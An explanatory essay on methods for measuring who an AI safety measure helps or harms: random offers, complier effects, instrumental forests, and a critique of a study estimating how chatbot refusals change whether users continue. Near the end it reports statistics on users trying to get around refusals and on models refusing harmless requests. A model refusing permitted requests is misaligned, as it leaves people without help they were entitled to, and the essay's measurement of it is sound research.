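# Which users does an AI safety measure change? Causal forests, instrumental forests and policy trees in evaluation

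## How a random offer measures a safety measure, and how an average can hide harm

An AI safety measure is a change that a company or public body makes to an AI system to reduce harm. It may be a rule about which requests a chatbot refuses, a warning above an answer, a filter on posts, or a setting that users can switch on. Evaluating a measure means finding out how it affects people, and the effect is rarely the same for everyone. For example, a warning may lead one user to see a doctor and another to turn to a worse source of advice.

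Economists and statisticians have developed tools for this problem, mostly in the study of health and public policy. A causal forest combines many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies with people's characteristics. An instrumental forest does the same when an experiment can randomise only the offer of a treatment, and a policy tree turns the estimates into a short rule about who should receive the treatment. These methods use a few definitions from the theory of experiments and require a choice between several kinds of average, which can affect whether a measure appears to do any good.

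### Scores on outputs and effects on people

In most safety testing, testers send a model a fixed set of prompts, and a person or a second model scores the replies. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but no users take part.

Such a score is less reliable than it looks, even as a description of the model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) paired every set of prompts from five popular safety benchmarks with every scoring method and ran the combinations on 13 open-source models. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did, and the choice of benchmark changed the order of the models in the middle of the ranking.

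The score also depends on which user the answer is scored for. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge rated each answer for a generic user, then again with a particular user's profile attached. The answers averaged about 5 on a seven-point scale ("safe") for the generic user, 5 to 6 for users of low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Adding personal details to the prompts did not close the gap, even when professionals had picked the details that mattered most for safety. These ratings are still a model's judgments of text. The team did not validate the judge against human ratings at scale, and nobody in the study acted on the advice.

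A trial with real people shows that a model can perform far better alone than people do with its help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios and randomly assigned to use either a chatbot or whatever source they would normally consult at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the relevant information, and users often failed to pass on the chatbot's correct suggestions. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the shortfall. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all far behind current ones, so the gap may well be smaller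 today.

Bean and colleagues tested medical advice, not a safety measure, but the effect of a safety measure also depends on what users do with a chatbot's response. A chatbot that refuses every request for a dangerous diet plan will get full marks on a refusal benchmark. Grading the refusals can't show whether a user then calls a clinic, gives up, or asks another chatbot.

### Why operators randomise an offer

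Usage logs don't reliably show the effect of a safer mode either. People who switch it on differ from people who leave it off, perhaps because they were already more worried, and comparing the two groups mixes that difference with the effect of the mode. Random assignment solves this because only chance then determines who is in each group. But a service can seldom make people use a safety measure. It can show a warning but can't make anyone read it, and it may be unwilling to withhold a protection from half its users for an experiment.

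The usual solution is a random offer, which statisticians call randomised encouragement. Randomly chosen people receive an invitation or a nudge, and everyone then decides whether to use the measure. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* describes this design for features that cannot have a control group. The company enables the feature for everybody in the test but shows a banner promoting it only to the treatment group. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* adds that forcing people to stick to their assignment can be unethical or require unreasonably large incentives. Its example is a trial in which randomly chosen physicians received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients at risk from flu, but the physicians and their patients decided who got the shot.

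A service can also limit the measure to people it invites, so the only people who don't follow their assignment are those who decline the invitation.

Some measures give users no choice. If a company filters every message sent by a random half of its users, those users get the filter whether they want it or not. Offer and treatment then coincide, take-up is 100%, and the effect of the offer is the effect of the measure. Many refusal policies work this way. When offer and treatment coincide, an instrumental forest is equivalent to a causal forest, according to the *instrumental_forest* page of the documentation for grf, an R package that fits both.

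### Potential outcomes and four kinds of user

Every user has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they use the measure and Y(0) if they do not. The effect on the user is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user. Lecture notes from the Institute for Research on Poverty illustrate this with military service, since a person either served or did not. Experiments therefore compare average outcomes across groups that random assignment has made alike.

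With a random offer, use also has two potential values, which are whether the person would use the measure if offered it and whether they would use it if not. The combinations of these two values give four types of people.

| Type | With the offer | Without the offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complier | uses the measure | does not use it |
| Never-taker | does not use it | does not use it |
| Always-taker | uses it | uses it |
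| Defier | does not use it | uses it |

A person's type depends on the offer. EGAP points out that encouraging people with a phone call instead of money can change the share of compliers, so different offers of the same treatment can measure its effect on different people.

Four quantities follow from these definitions.

- **The effect of the offer**, or intention-to-treat (ITT) effect, is the average outcome among people who got the offer minus the average among people who did not. It counts everyone, including those who ignored the offer.
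- **The complier effect**, or local average treatment effect (LATE), is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among compliers. Imbens and Angrist (1994) introduced the term.
- **The conditional average effect** (CATE) is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among all people who share given characteristics, such as age or past use of the service.
- **The conditional complier effect** (CLATE) is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among compliers who share those characteristics.

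### From the offer to the effect of use

A researcher cannot tell whether a given person is a complier, because someone who got the offer and used the measure might be an always-taker who would have used it anyway. The share of each type is easier to estimate. In EGAP's worked example, 90 of 100 people in the treatment group take the treatment, as do 10 of 100 in the control group. If there are no defiers, the 10 refusals in the treatment group mean that about 10% of people are never-takers, and the 10 uses in the control group mean that about 10% are always-takers. The remaining 80% or so are compliers. Their share equals the take-up, which is the rate of use with the offer minus the rate without it.

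Never-takers go without the treatment in both groups and always-takers have it in both. If the offer matters only through use, it changes nothing for either type, and the whole effect of the offer must come from compliers. The ITT effect is therefore the complier effect multiplied by the share of compliers, and rearranging gives

LATE = ITT effect / take-up.

In EGAP's example, the average outcome is 50 with the offer and 10 without it, so the ITT effect is 40 and the complier effect is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The guide also supplies matching toy data, in which the treatment raises every complier's outcome by 50. Comparing users with non-users in those data gives a difference of only 20, because never-takers happen to have high outcomes and always-takers low ones.

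The formula depends on five assumptions.

The service has to choose at random who gets the offer. If it invites new users at a higher rate than old ones, the analyst has to compare users who got the offer with those who didn't within each of those groups, then combine the results.

The offer must change use, a condition called relevance. Dividing the ITT effect by a small take-up magnifies noise along with the effect. EGAP's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the complier effect is roughly the standard error of the ITT effect divided by take-up, so at a take-up of 5% it is about 20 times as large.

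The **exclusion** assumption requires that the offer affect the outcome only by changing use. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes remark that this assumption is, or should be, more controversial than random assignment. An invitation to a "safer mode", for example, implies that someone considers the ordinary mode unsafe, and some people will change their behaviour after reading it without ever touching the setting. If take-up is 36% and the message alone moves the average outcome by one point, the formula wrongly attributes nearly three points to the measure. Sending the control group a neutral message of similar length can reduce the problem, but no statistical test can fully rule it out.

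**Monotonicity** means that there are no defiers, people who would turn on a protection by themselves but refuse it when a company pushes it on them. If there are defiers, the ratio estimates a weighted difference between the effect on compliers and the effect on defiers (de Chaisemartin, 2017). Suppose that 35% of users are compliers who gain 10 points from a measure and 10% are defiers who would gain 40. The offer raises the average by 3.5 points through the compliers and lowers it by 4 through the defiers. Dividing the net change of −0.5 points by the net take-up of 25% gives −2 points, even though the measure helps both groups. If only invited people can use the measure, there can be no defiers.

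The comparison assumes **no interference**, meaning that one person's offer does not change another person's outcome. This assumption can fail when users pass on safety advice to friends or read each other's posts. If the advice also helps people in the control group, the measure looks weaker than it is. Experimenters often respond by randomising whole neighbourhoods, classes or teams.

The same division works within any group of people who share characteristics x:

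CLATE(x) = ITT effect among people with x / take-up among people with x.

Simple arithmetic is enough for this when there are two groups. When there are dozens of characteristics and we don't know in advance which of them matter, we need a method such as an instrumental forest, which averages over many trees that each split people where their estimated effects differ.

### The safer-mode example

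This example and its numbers are invented. A chat service has 10,000 users and invites a random half of them to switch on a safer mode, which steers conversations about personal crises towards human help. Uninvited users cannot use the mode, so there are no always-takers and no defiers. The outcome is whether a user seeks human help within 30 days, and the service counts more help-seeking as better.

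Group A makes up 80% of the users and Group B the other 20%. When invited, 30% of Group A switch the mode on, and it raises their chance of seeking help by 10 percentage points. In Group B, 60% switch it on when invited, and it lowers their chance by 20 points, perhaps because they take the redirection as a rejection.

| | Group A | Group B | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited users | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
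| Take-up | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Users who switch the mode on | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Complier effect (LATE), points | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| Effect of the offer (ITT), points | +3 | −12 | 0 |
| Change in number seeking help | +120 | −120 | 0 |

The effect of the offer in each group is take-up times the complier effect: 0.3 × 10 = +3 in Group A and 0.6 × (−20) = −12 in Group B. Averaged over all users, that is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−12) = 0. Dividing by the overall take-up of 36% leaves 0. An analyst who looked only at the last column would report that the safer mode makes no difference, when 120 people sought help because of it and another 120 who would have sought help did not. (Strictly, those are net figures. The −20 is itself an average, and some members of Group B may have benefited.)

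A larger sample would not reveal the harm in the overall figure, because the average effect really is zero. If about a quarter of users would seek help anyway, the standard error of the ITT effect is roughly 1 point in Group A and 2 points in Group B, so effects of +3 and −12 would both be clearly distinguishable from chance if the analyst estimated them separately. The main obstacle to seeing the harm is thinking to split the users this way.

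### Why the averages disagree

A third way to summarize the experiment is to average the conditional complier effects of the two groups, +10 and −20, over the whole population of users, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +4. The mode now looks mildly beneficial only because the weights have changed, since the data are the same.

*A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) gives the weights behind each average. The LATE weights each group by its share of the population times its take-up, because it averages over compliers and a group with higher take-up has more compliers for its size. Group A gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and Group B gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, a ratio of two to one, so Group B makes up a third of the compliers although it is only a fifth of the users. The average CLATE ignores take-up and weights the groups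 by population share, four to one. The average CLATE will therefore look better than the LATE when the people most eager to accept a measure are also the people it harms, and worse when they are the people who benefit most.

Standard software does not always report the average the analyst has in mind. According to the grf documentation, *average_treatment_effect* applied to an instrumental forest estimates the average of the conditional complier effects over the population. On the safer-mode data, that average is +4. A colleague who divided the ITT effect by take-up would get 0, and both the analyst and the colleague would probably call their result "the local average treatment effect".

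Słoczyński and colleagues discuss a common regression specification that lets the offer's effect on use differ between groups but assumes a single effect of use on the outcome. The weight it gives each group grows with the square of the group's take-up. In the safer-mode example, the two groups then count equally (0.8 × 0.3² and 0.2 × 0.6² are both 0.072), and the regression would give −5 points, compared with the earlier results of +4 and 0 from the same experiment.

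Słoczyński and colleagues compare these estimates in data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon. In the full sample of 23,441 people, the LATE and the two regression averages are nearly equal, at about one extra outpatient visit in six months. Among 58 people in three-person households, the LATE is 4.0 visits, while the regression with squared take-up gives 2.3. The estimated effects in the three waves of the survey were about 1, 6 and 5 visits, and weighting those by the number of people in each wave, as the average CLATE does, gives about 4.5. A sample of 58 is too small to tell us much about health insurance, but it shows that the choice of weights can change the estimate in real data.

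Which average to use depends on the decision. The ITT effect of 0 applies if a service is considering inviting everyone and letting them choose. The LATE of 0 is the average effect on people who use the mode because of this invitation, so it is the figure for whether the mode helped its actual users on average. The +4 is the closest estimate of the effect of making the mode compulsory, but it requires the extra assumption that never-takers would respond like the compliers in their own group. In Group A, 70% of invited users declined. If the mode would do nothing for people who decline it, making it compulsory would again produce an average effect of 0.

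In this example, the best use of the invitation is to send it only to Group A, but none of the three shows this. Doing so would raise help-seeking by 3 points among the four-fifths of users in Group A, or 2.4 points overall, and would spare Group B. A policy tree automates this kind of choice when there are many characteristics to consider.

### What the 2026 trial guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines as common rules for experiments that give some people access to an AI system and others not. It is a workshop paper from ICML, a machine-learning conference, and not an official standard. Its authors say that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The paper focuses mainly on human performance, but most of its advice also applies to safety measures.

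Guideline 13 covers participants who do not do what the experiment assigned them to do. It recommends that researchers track actual use with objective measures such as activity logs, and define compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. It makes the ITT analysis primary and the complier effect a "sensitivity check". The paper's glossary instead treats the two effects as answers to different questions and recommends reporting them separately, with the ITT effect used for decisions about deploying a system at scale, where uptake will vary, and the complier effect for people who actually engage with it. The glossary's advice is better, because a sensitivity check re-estimates one quantity under other assumptions, while the ITT and complier effects are two different quantities. A difference between them does not suggest that either estimate is fragile.

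For the safer mode, a report that followed Guideline 13 exactly would give two estimates of zero. Following Guideline 8 would reveal the harm. It recommends planning for differences between subgroups and warns that "mean effects can mask harm to subgroups". Researchers should name the subgroups beforehand, test whether the effect differs between groups instead of testing each group separately, and keep planned analyses apart from exploratory ones. According to Guideline 9, a test for a difference in effects needs about four times the sample of a test for the main effect. The paper also recommends requiring p-values below 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, which raises the required sample further.

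This is sensible protection against finding patterns in noise, but it works only if someone thought of Group B in advance. The guidelines suggest defining subgroups by baseline skill, familiarity with AI, demographics and type of task. If the users a measure harms share an unexpected combination of traits, a short list of subgroups will probably miss them. This is the main argument for forests, which use part of the data to look for the groups and the rest to estimate the effects.

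### Has anyone done this for an AI safety measure?

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no evaluation that combines a random offer, an instrumental forest and a policy tree to study a deployed AI safety measure. The search did not cover company websites or the news, where an example may exist, and companies may also run such analyses without publishing them.

Existing studies cover the methods and the AI trials separately. *Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia's conditional cash transfer scheme* (2025) combines an instrumental forest, best linear predictors (regressions that summarise who responds more) and a policy tree, but it studies cash payments and maternal health care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial that gave patients free access to a medical chatbot before their appointments. Patients used it before 17.1% of the visits for which they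 had access, and the study estimates both the effect of access and the effect of use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) estimates both effects for an AI assistant that Alibaba offered to customer-service staff. Both AI experiments had incomplete take-up, but they offered helpful tools that had no protective purpose.

Two other studies come closer to safety. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), people who had posted toxic comments agreed to take part and were then randomly assigned either to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour or not to. Their later behaviour showed no statistically significant change on average. The chatbot may have had no effect, or it may have calmed some people and provoked others. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for selecting people to talk with a chatbot that argues against conspiracy beliefs, while limiting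 the harm rate, the share of people who receive the treatment and end up worse off for it. Its data come from an experiment in which participants were already in the conversation, so the method did not have to deal with an offer that most people turn down.

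## Refusals in chatbot logs: the same model, different users

When a chatbot declines a request, some users rephrase it, some give up and some try another service. The cleanest way to measure these reactions would be to refuse a random half of borderline requests and answer the rest, but Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives several reasons why companies rarely can. The company would have to deliberately answer requests that the model should refuse under its own policy. Many apps run on a model that another company controls, so they have no refusal setting to randomise, and switching to a different model would also change quality, style, speed and price. An experiment run today also can't show how users reacted to a model in 2023.

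Kireyev instead looks for a natural experiment. A language model picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely words. The same model can therefore refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. If the two conversations differ only in these random picks, comparing what the users do next gives the effect of the refusal.

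*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models waver like this by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 12% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a different verdict in at least one of the five runs. Copyright requests wavered most. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of 20 replies fell into the same category (refusal, partial answer or full answer), while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. Chance variation therefore occurs mostly where a model's rules are vague. Researchers who rely on it can learn about borderline requests but almost nothing about requests the model always refuses, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

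### The logs and the matching

Kireyev analyzed 354,127 conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demo site where visitors chose a model from a list, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev treats each model in each pool as a separate "cell", which gives 19 cells: nine from LMSYS, three from WildChat's general traffic, and seven from a WildChat pool that contains only messages flagged as risky. A message counts as risky if OpenAI's moderation tool scores it above 0.01, a low threshold.

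Kireyev applied the same cut-off to every pool before estimating anything, so even the "general traffic" results describe only risky messages.

Thirteen cells had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. To qualify, a cell needed at least 500 refused conversations, enough overlap between refused and answered prompts, and a 95% confidence interval no wider than 12 points, calculated as if conversations were independent.

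In Kireyev's study, an AI judge decided whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and a second judge agreed with it on 89% of first replies. Kireyev counts refusals that cite safety, policy or a lack of capability. In the LMSYS cells with a reported rate, they make up 6% to 22% of replies, depending on the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts refusals at about 2.5% of sampled LMSYS replies and under 1% in WildChat. The samples differ, but a gap that large probably also reflects different definitions of refusal.

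The outcome is whether the user sends another message after that first reply.

To find comparable conversations, Kireyev turned each opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Kireyev then paired a refused conversation with an answered one if their embeddings were close and their moderation scores differed by no more than 0.01. Some pairs have identical opening messages. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo contain the same request for the synopsis of an invented cartoon episode, which the model refused nine times and answered once.

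Matching drops every conversation that has no close match. Kireyev's main estimates use all the conversations and adjust for prompt content with a doubly robust score.

### The doubly robust score, term by term

Let T be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered, let Y be 1 if the user sent another message, and let X be the embedding together with the moderation score. The method fits three prediction models:

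- m₁(X) is the predicted chance that the user continues after a refusal.
- m₀(X) is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer.
- e(X) is the predicted chance that the model refuses, known as the propensity.

Kireyev splits the data into five parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the other four, so that no conversation influences its own prediction. The score printed in the paper's method section is

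ψ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T(Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X)).

An invented example with two kinds of prompt shows what each term does.

| | Mild prompts | Risky prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 20 | 80 |
| Users who continue after a refusal | 50% | 20% |
| Users who continue after an answer | 60% | 40% |
| Effect of a refusal, points | −10 | −20 |

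Suppose the model refuses a mild prompt and the user leaves. The first part of the score, m₁ − m₀, is the predicted effect of a refusal, 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The second part corrects the prediction using the actual outcome. The user had a predicted 0.5 chance of continuing but left, so the error is −0.5. The model refuses only one mild prompt in five, so this conversation represents five, and dividing the error by e = 0.2 gives −2.5. The last part is zero because the model did not answer. The total is −2.6, which is not a plausible effect on anyone. Individual scores are very noisy, and only their average estimates the effect.

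The correction makes the score doubly robust. Suppose the predicted share of users who continue after an answer to a mild prompt is 70%, when the true figure is 60%. The first part of the score then gives −20 points for mild prompts instead of −10. But users who got answers continue 10 points less often than predicted, and if the propensity is right, the last term adds those 10 points back. If the predictions of Y are right and the propensity is wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, even when multiplied by the wrong weight. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong.

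### The printed formula has a different target

In the example, a refusal lowers the chance that a user continues by an average of 15 points across all 200 conversations. The average is 18 points across the 100 refused conversations, because 80 of those began with a risky prompt. In the raw data, 26% of the refused users continue, compared with 56% of the others, which is a gap of 30 points.

Kireyev says that the target is the effect on refused conversations, which statisticians call the average treatment effect on the treated. That is a sensible choice for a company that wonders what its existing refusals cost. But the printed score estimates the average over everyone. The documentation of ehrapy, a Python package for health records, gives the same formula for that purpose. A score for the refused conversations is

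ψ = [T(Y − m₀(X)) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(X)) · e(X) / (1 − e(X))] / p,

where p is the overall share of conversations that the model refused. The prediction m₁ has disappeared, since the data already show how refused users behaved and the analyst only has to estimate what they would have done after an answer. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) and the article *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated* (2022) both build their estimators for the treated in this way.

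The worked example in Kireyev's appendix, one of the refused cartoon requests, uses the correct score. The user left, m₀ was 0.293 and p was 0.1632, so the score is (0 − 0.293) / 0.1632, or about −1.80. The formula in the method section would give −0.32. According to the appendix, re-running the whole calculation reproduces the published −13.39 points for that cell. The mistake therefore seems to be in the description of the method, not in the results.

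### What happened after a refusal

The table gives the 13 main estimates. The last column helps in interpreting the others. It follows from figures in the paper's appendix on labelling errors, but is not in the paper itself.

| Model | Pool | Effect of a refusal, points (95% interval) | Would have continued after an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-13b (base) | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | 7% |
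| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 30% |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 30% |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | 11% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | 24% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 10% |
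| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 2% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 34% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 28% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 31% |

In seven cells, refusals made users significantly less likely to send another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, a refusal cut the share of users who continued from about 28% to 14%.

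The other six estimates are not clearly different from zero, but refusals could still be harmful in those cells. With GPT-4.1-mini, only about 2% of these users would have continued even if the model had answered, so a refusal could have lowered that figure by about 2 points at most.

Adjusting for the prompt substantially changes the estimates in some cells. Users whom Koala-13b refused were 21 points less likely to continue than its other users, but the adjusted estimate is only −3 points. Koala mostly refused risky prompts, and people who send those tend to stop early whatever the reply. A company relying on the raw gap would have overstated the effect of refusing about sevenfold. The raw gap can also err in the other direction. For GPT-4o-mini in the risky pool, it is +2 points, while the adjusted estimate is about −5, though its interval includes zero.

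Refusals by GPT-4o lower continuation by 7.6 points on general traffic and by 2.9 points in the risky pool. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are, since the model is the same in both pools. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The two intervals overlap, and if the pools are independent, the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. Users in the general pool were also more likely to continue in the first place, so the contrast is smaller in proportional terms, with refusals cutting continuation by 42% there and by 29% in the risky pool. The pools differ in their prompts as well as their users.

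Only GPT-3.5-turbo has a sizeable positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users. After a refusal in this cell, 78% of the follow-up messages with any text repeated the request or pressed harder for it. However, the share is also 78% across all 13 cells combined, so it cannot explain why this cell stands out. The matching gives better evidence for Kireyev's explanation. When Kireyev allowed only pairs of conversations from different users, the matched estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9, which suggests that the extra messages came from people who repeatedly resubmitted the same prompts. The positive estimate may also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2.

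### Is it bad when a user leaves?

Kireyev calls the drop in continuation a retention cost, to be weighed against the benefit of refusing harmful requests. This is reasonable for a company that sells subscriptions, but for someone evaluating a safety measure it is less clear whether continuation should go up or down. The safer mode in the previous section's example is supposed to move people in crisis from the chatbot to human help. A user who closes the chat and phones a relative is a success for that measure, but would appear in these logs as disengaged.

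Users can leave a mental-health chat after a refusal for very different reasons. In interviews reported in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), some users came to accept a refusal as appropriate, and one took it as a sign of "getting too worked up". Another switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. ChatGPT's logs can look identical for a user who has calmed down and one who has gone to a competitor for the same answer.

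Some users counted as having left after a refusal may have continued in another conversation. In the three largest risky WildChat cells, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs join two conversations from the same internet address. In one pair, the user sent the same prompt twice in the same month, abandoned the conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo refused, and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the user got the answer by opening a new chat, so the refusal neither drove the user away nor prevented harm. Comparing different users does not remove this problem, because a user who starts again elsewhere still counts as having left the refused conversation.

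Continuing the conversation after a refusal is just as ambiguous as leaving. Across the 13 cells, a fifth of the written follow-ups to a refusal tried to get around it, compared with 6.5% of follow-ups to an answer. From a safety point of view, it might have been better if those users had stopped. Even when no refusal is involved, a longer conversation is not necessarily a better one. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot in which participants rated their own chatbot conversations, found that people reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those without.

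The time scale matters too. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed about a year of logs from 36 undergraduates. When ChatGPT often told a student that it could not do something, the student used it less the following week but kept using it for more weeks overall. I would not rely on the second result, because it comes from a model with 23 predictors for 36 people. Still, one unsent message is weak evidence of whether someone will come back.

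A better outcome to measure would be whether the refusal served its purpose, such as whether someone who asked for a crash diet went on to find safer advice. Chat logs rarely contain that information, so researchers would have to collect it through surveys or follow-up contact.

### How much of it is really chance?

The natural experiment works only if, after accounting for the prompt, nothing else affects both refusal and continuation. Kireyev calls this an assumption that the data cannot test. It would fail if, for example, the embedding missed a turn of phrase that makes the model refuse and is typical of users who give up easily.

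Refusals in these logs were usually predictable from the prompt. In the nine WildChat cells, given one refused and one answered conversation at random, the propensity model gave the refused one the higher probability of refusal 88% to 95% of the time. The accidental experiment is therefore limited to the fairly small set of prompts where refusal was uncertain, and outside that set the estimates depend on the prediction models. In the extreme case, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate.

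Even within the uncertain zone, the fitted propensities can be rough. GPT-4-Turbo refused the cartoon request in nine of ten conversations, yet the fitted chance of refusal was 56% for one of the refused conversations and 50% for the answered one. Ten conversations is a small sample, but if the true chance were 56%, the model would refuse nine or more only about 3% of the time.

Kireyev checked the results against estimates from near-duplicate pairs, which rely least on modelling. These are also negative in all seven significant cells, but their size sometimes differs a lot, at −30.6 points instead of −17.4 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and −3.8 instead of −9.8 for the January 2024 version. When Kireyev added the date to the analysis, the estimates in the three largest risky cells moved by at most 0.13 points, even though GPT-4-Turbo's refusal rate tripled over the period.

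Another check measures how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result for the matched pairs. In six of the 13 cells, it would have to at least triple the odds of refusal for one member of a pair relative to the other. Two of those six are Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, where the main estimate was not significant, so only four of the seven significant results are this robust.

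I think refusals probably made users of the older GPT-4 models less likely to continue, but I am much less certain about the size of the effect.

### A cleaner version of the same experiment

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how a service could avoid most of these worries. Each time a user sends a prompt, the service generates two replies, shows one at random, and stores the other. It then keeps only the conversations in which one reply was a refusal and the other an answer. The effect of a refusal is

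E[Y | refusal shown, answer stored] − E[Y | answer shown, refusal stored].

Both groups consist of users whose prompt the model could have either answered or refused, and chance alone decided which reply they saw. This holds even if the users differ in ways that nobody has recorded, so the comparison doesn't require an embedding or a propensity model. Users see only what the model would have produced in normal operation, which also weakens the ethical objection to experimenting with refusals. The main extra work is a second call to the model, which the service can make later for a sample of conversations.

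For logs that already exist, Athey and colleagues suggest running the same prompt through the same model many times and counting the refusals. The resulting refusal rate is a measured propensity that replaces the fitted one. The re-runs require the exact model version, settings and preceding context, and companies have withdrawn some older models. A simple test of the approach is that, among prompts the model refuses in 30% of the re-runs, it should have refused about 30% of the original users.

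The paired design still depends on prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, half of that prompt's pairs will contain one refusal and one answer. At a refusal rate of 90%, only 18% will, and a prompt that the model always refuses contributes nothing. The result is therefore an average that gives the most weight to prompts refused about half the time, and it can differ from the effect on all refused conversations.

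Wavering may also become less common. The newest model in Kireyev's data dates from April 2025, and companies have since changed how they handle risky requests. Anthropic reports that its 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests on ordinary policy topics. For cybersecurity, it uses separate classifiers around Fable 5.1 and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when Fable 5's filters flag a request, another model can answer it in place of an outright refusal. This handover is a different treatment from a refusal, so Kireyev's numbers do not apply to it. If a classifier always gives the same result for the same prompt, there is no accidental experiment to analyse, and a company would have to randomise something deliberately, such as the threshold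 for borderline scores.

The wording of refusals matters as well. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, Kireyev estimates a loss of 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, though the intervals overlap. The direction is consistent with *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a controlled study of opinions rather than behaviour, in which people rated refusals with an explanation less harshly than blunt ones.

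### What user histories and a causal forest would add

Kireyev compares pools of conversations and does not estimate how the effect varies with users' traits. An average effect of −13 points could mean that most users become a little less likely to continue, or that a minority leave almost every time while others become more likely to continue.

WildChat attaches a scrambled internet address to each conversation, which would allow a closer analysis of individual users. For GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023, 93% of the conversations come from addresses that appear more than once. An analyst could use a person's earlier conversations to record how often they continue after an answer, whether the model has refused them before, how they reacted, and what they tend to ask about. This information must come from before the refusal being studied, because the refusal may affect later behaviour. The same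 analysis is impossible with LMSYS, which has no user identifiers.

These histories would make the basic comparison more credible by revealing some of the hidden differences between users. They would also give a causal forest user characteristics to split on. The forest might show, for instance, that refusals drive away first-time users and lead experienced ones to retry. An instrumental forest would be unnecessary here, since users cannot decline a refusal.

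Data would limit this analysis more than it might appear, because the 36,410 conversations in the GPT-4-Turbo cell come from only 4,483 users. The standard error of the cell's estimate is about 3.2 points. If an analyst split the users in half, the standard error of the difference between the two halves' effects would be about 6.4 points. The effects would have to differ by nearly 13 points, as much as the average effect, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Detecting differences would be harder still for a forest that searches through dozens of characteristics.

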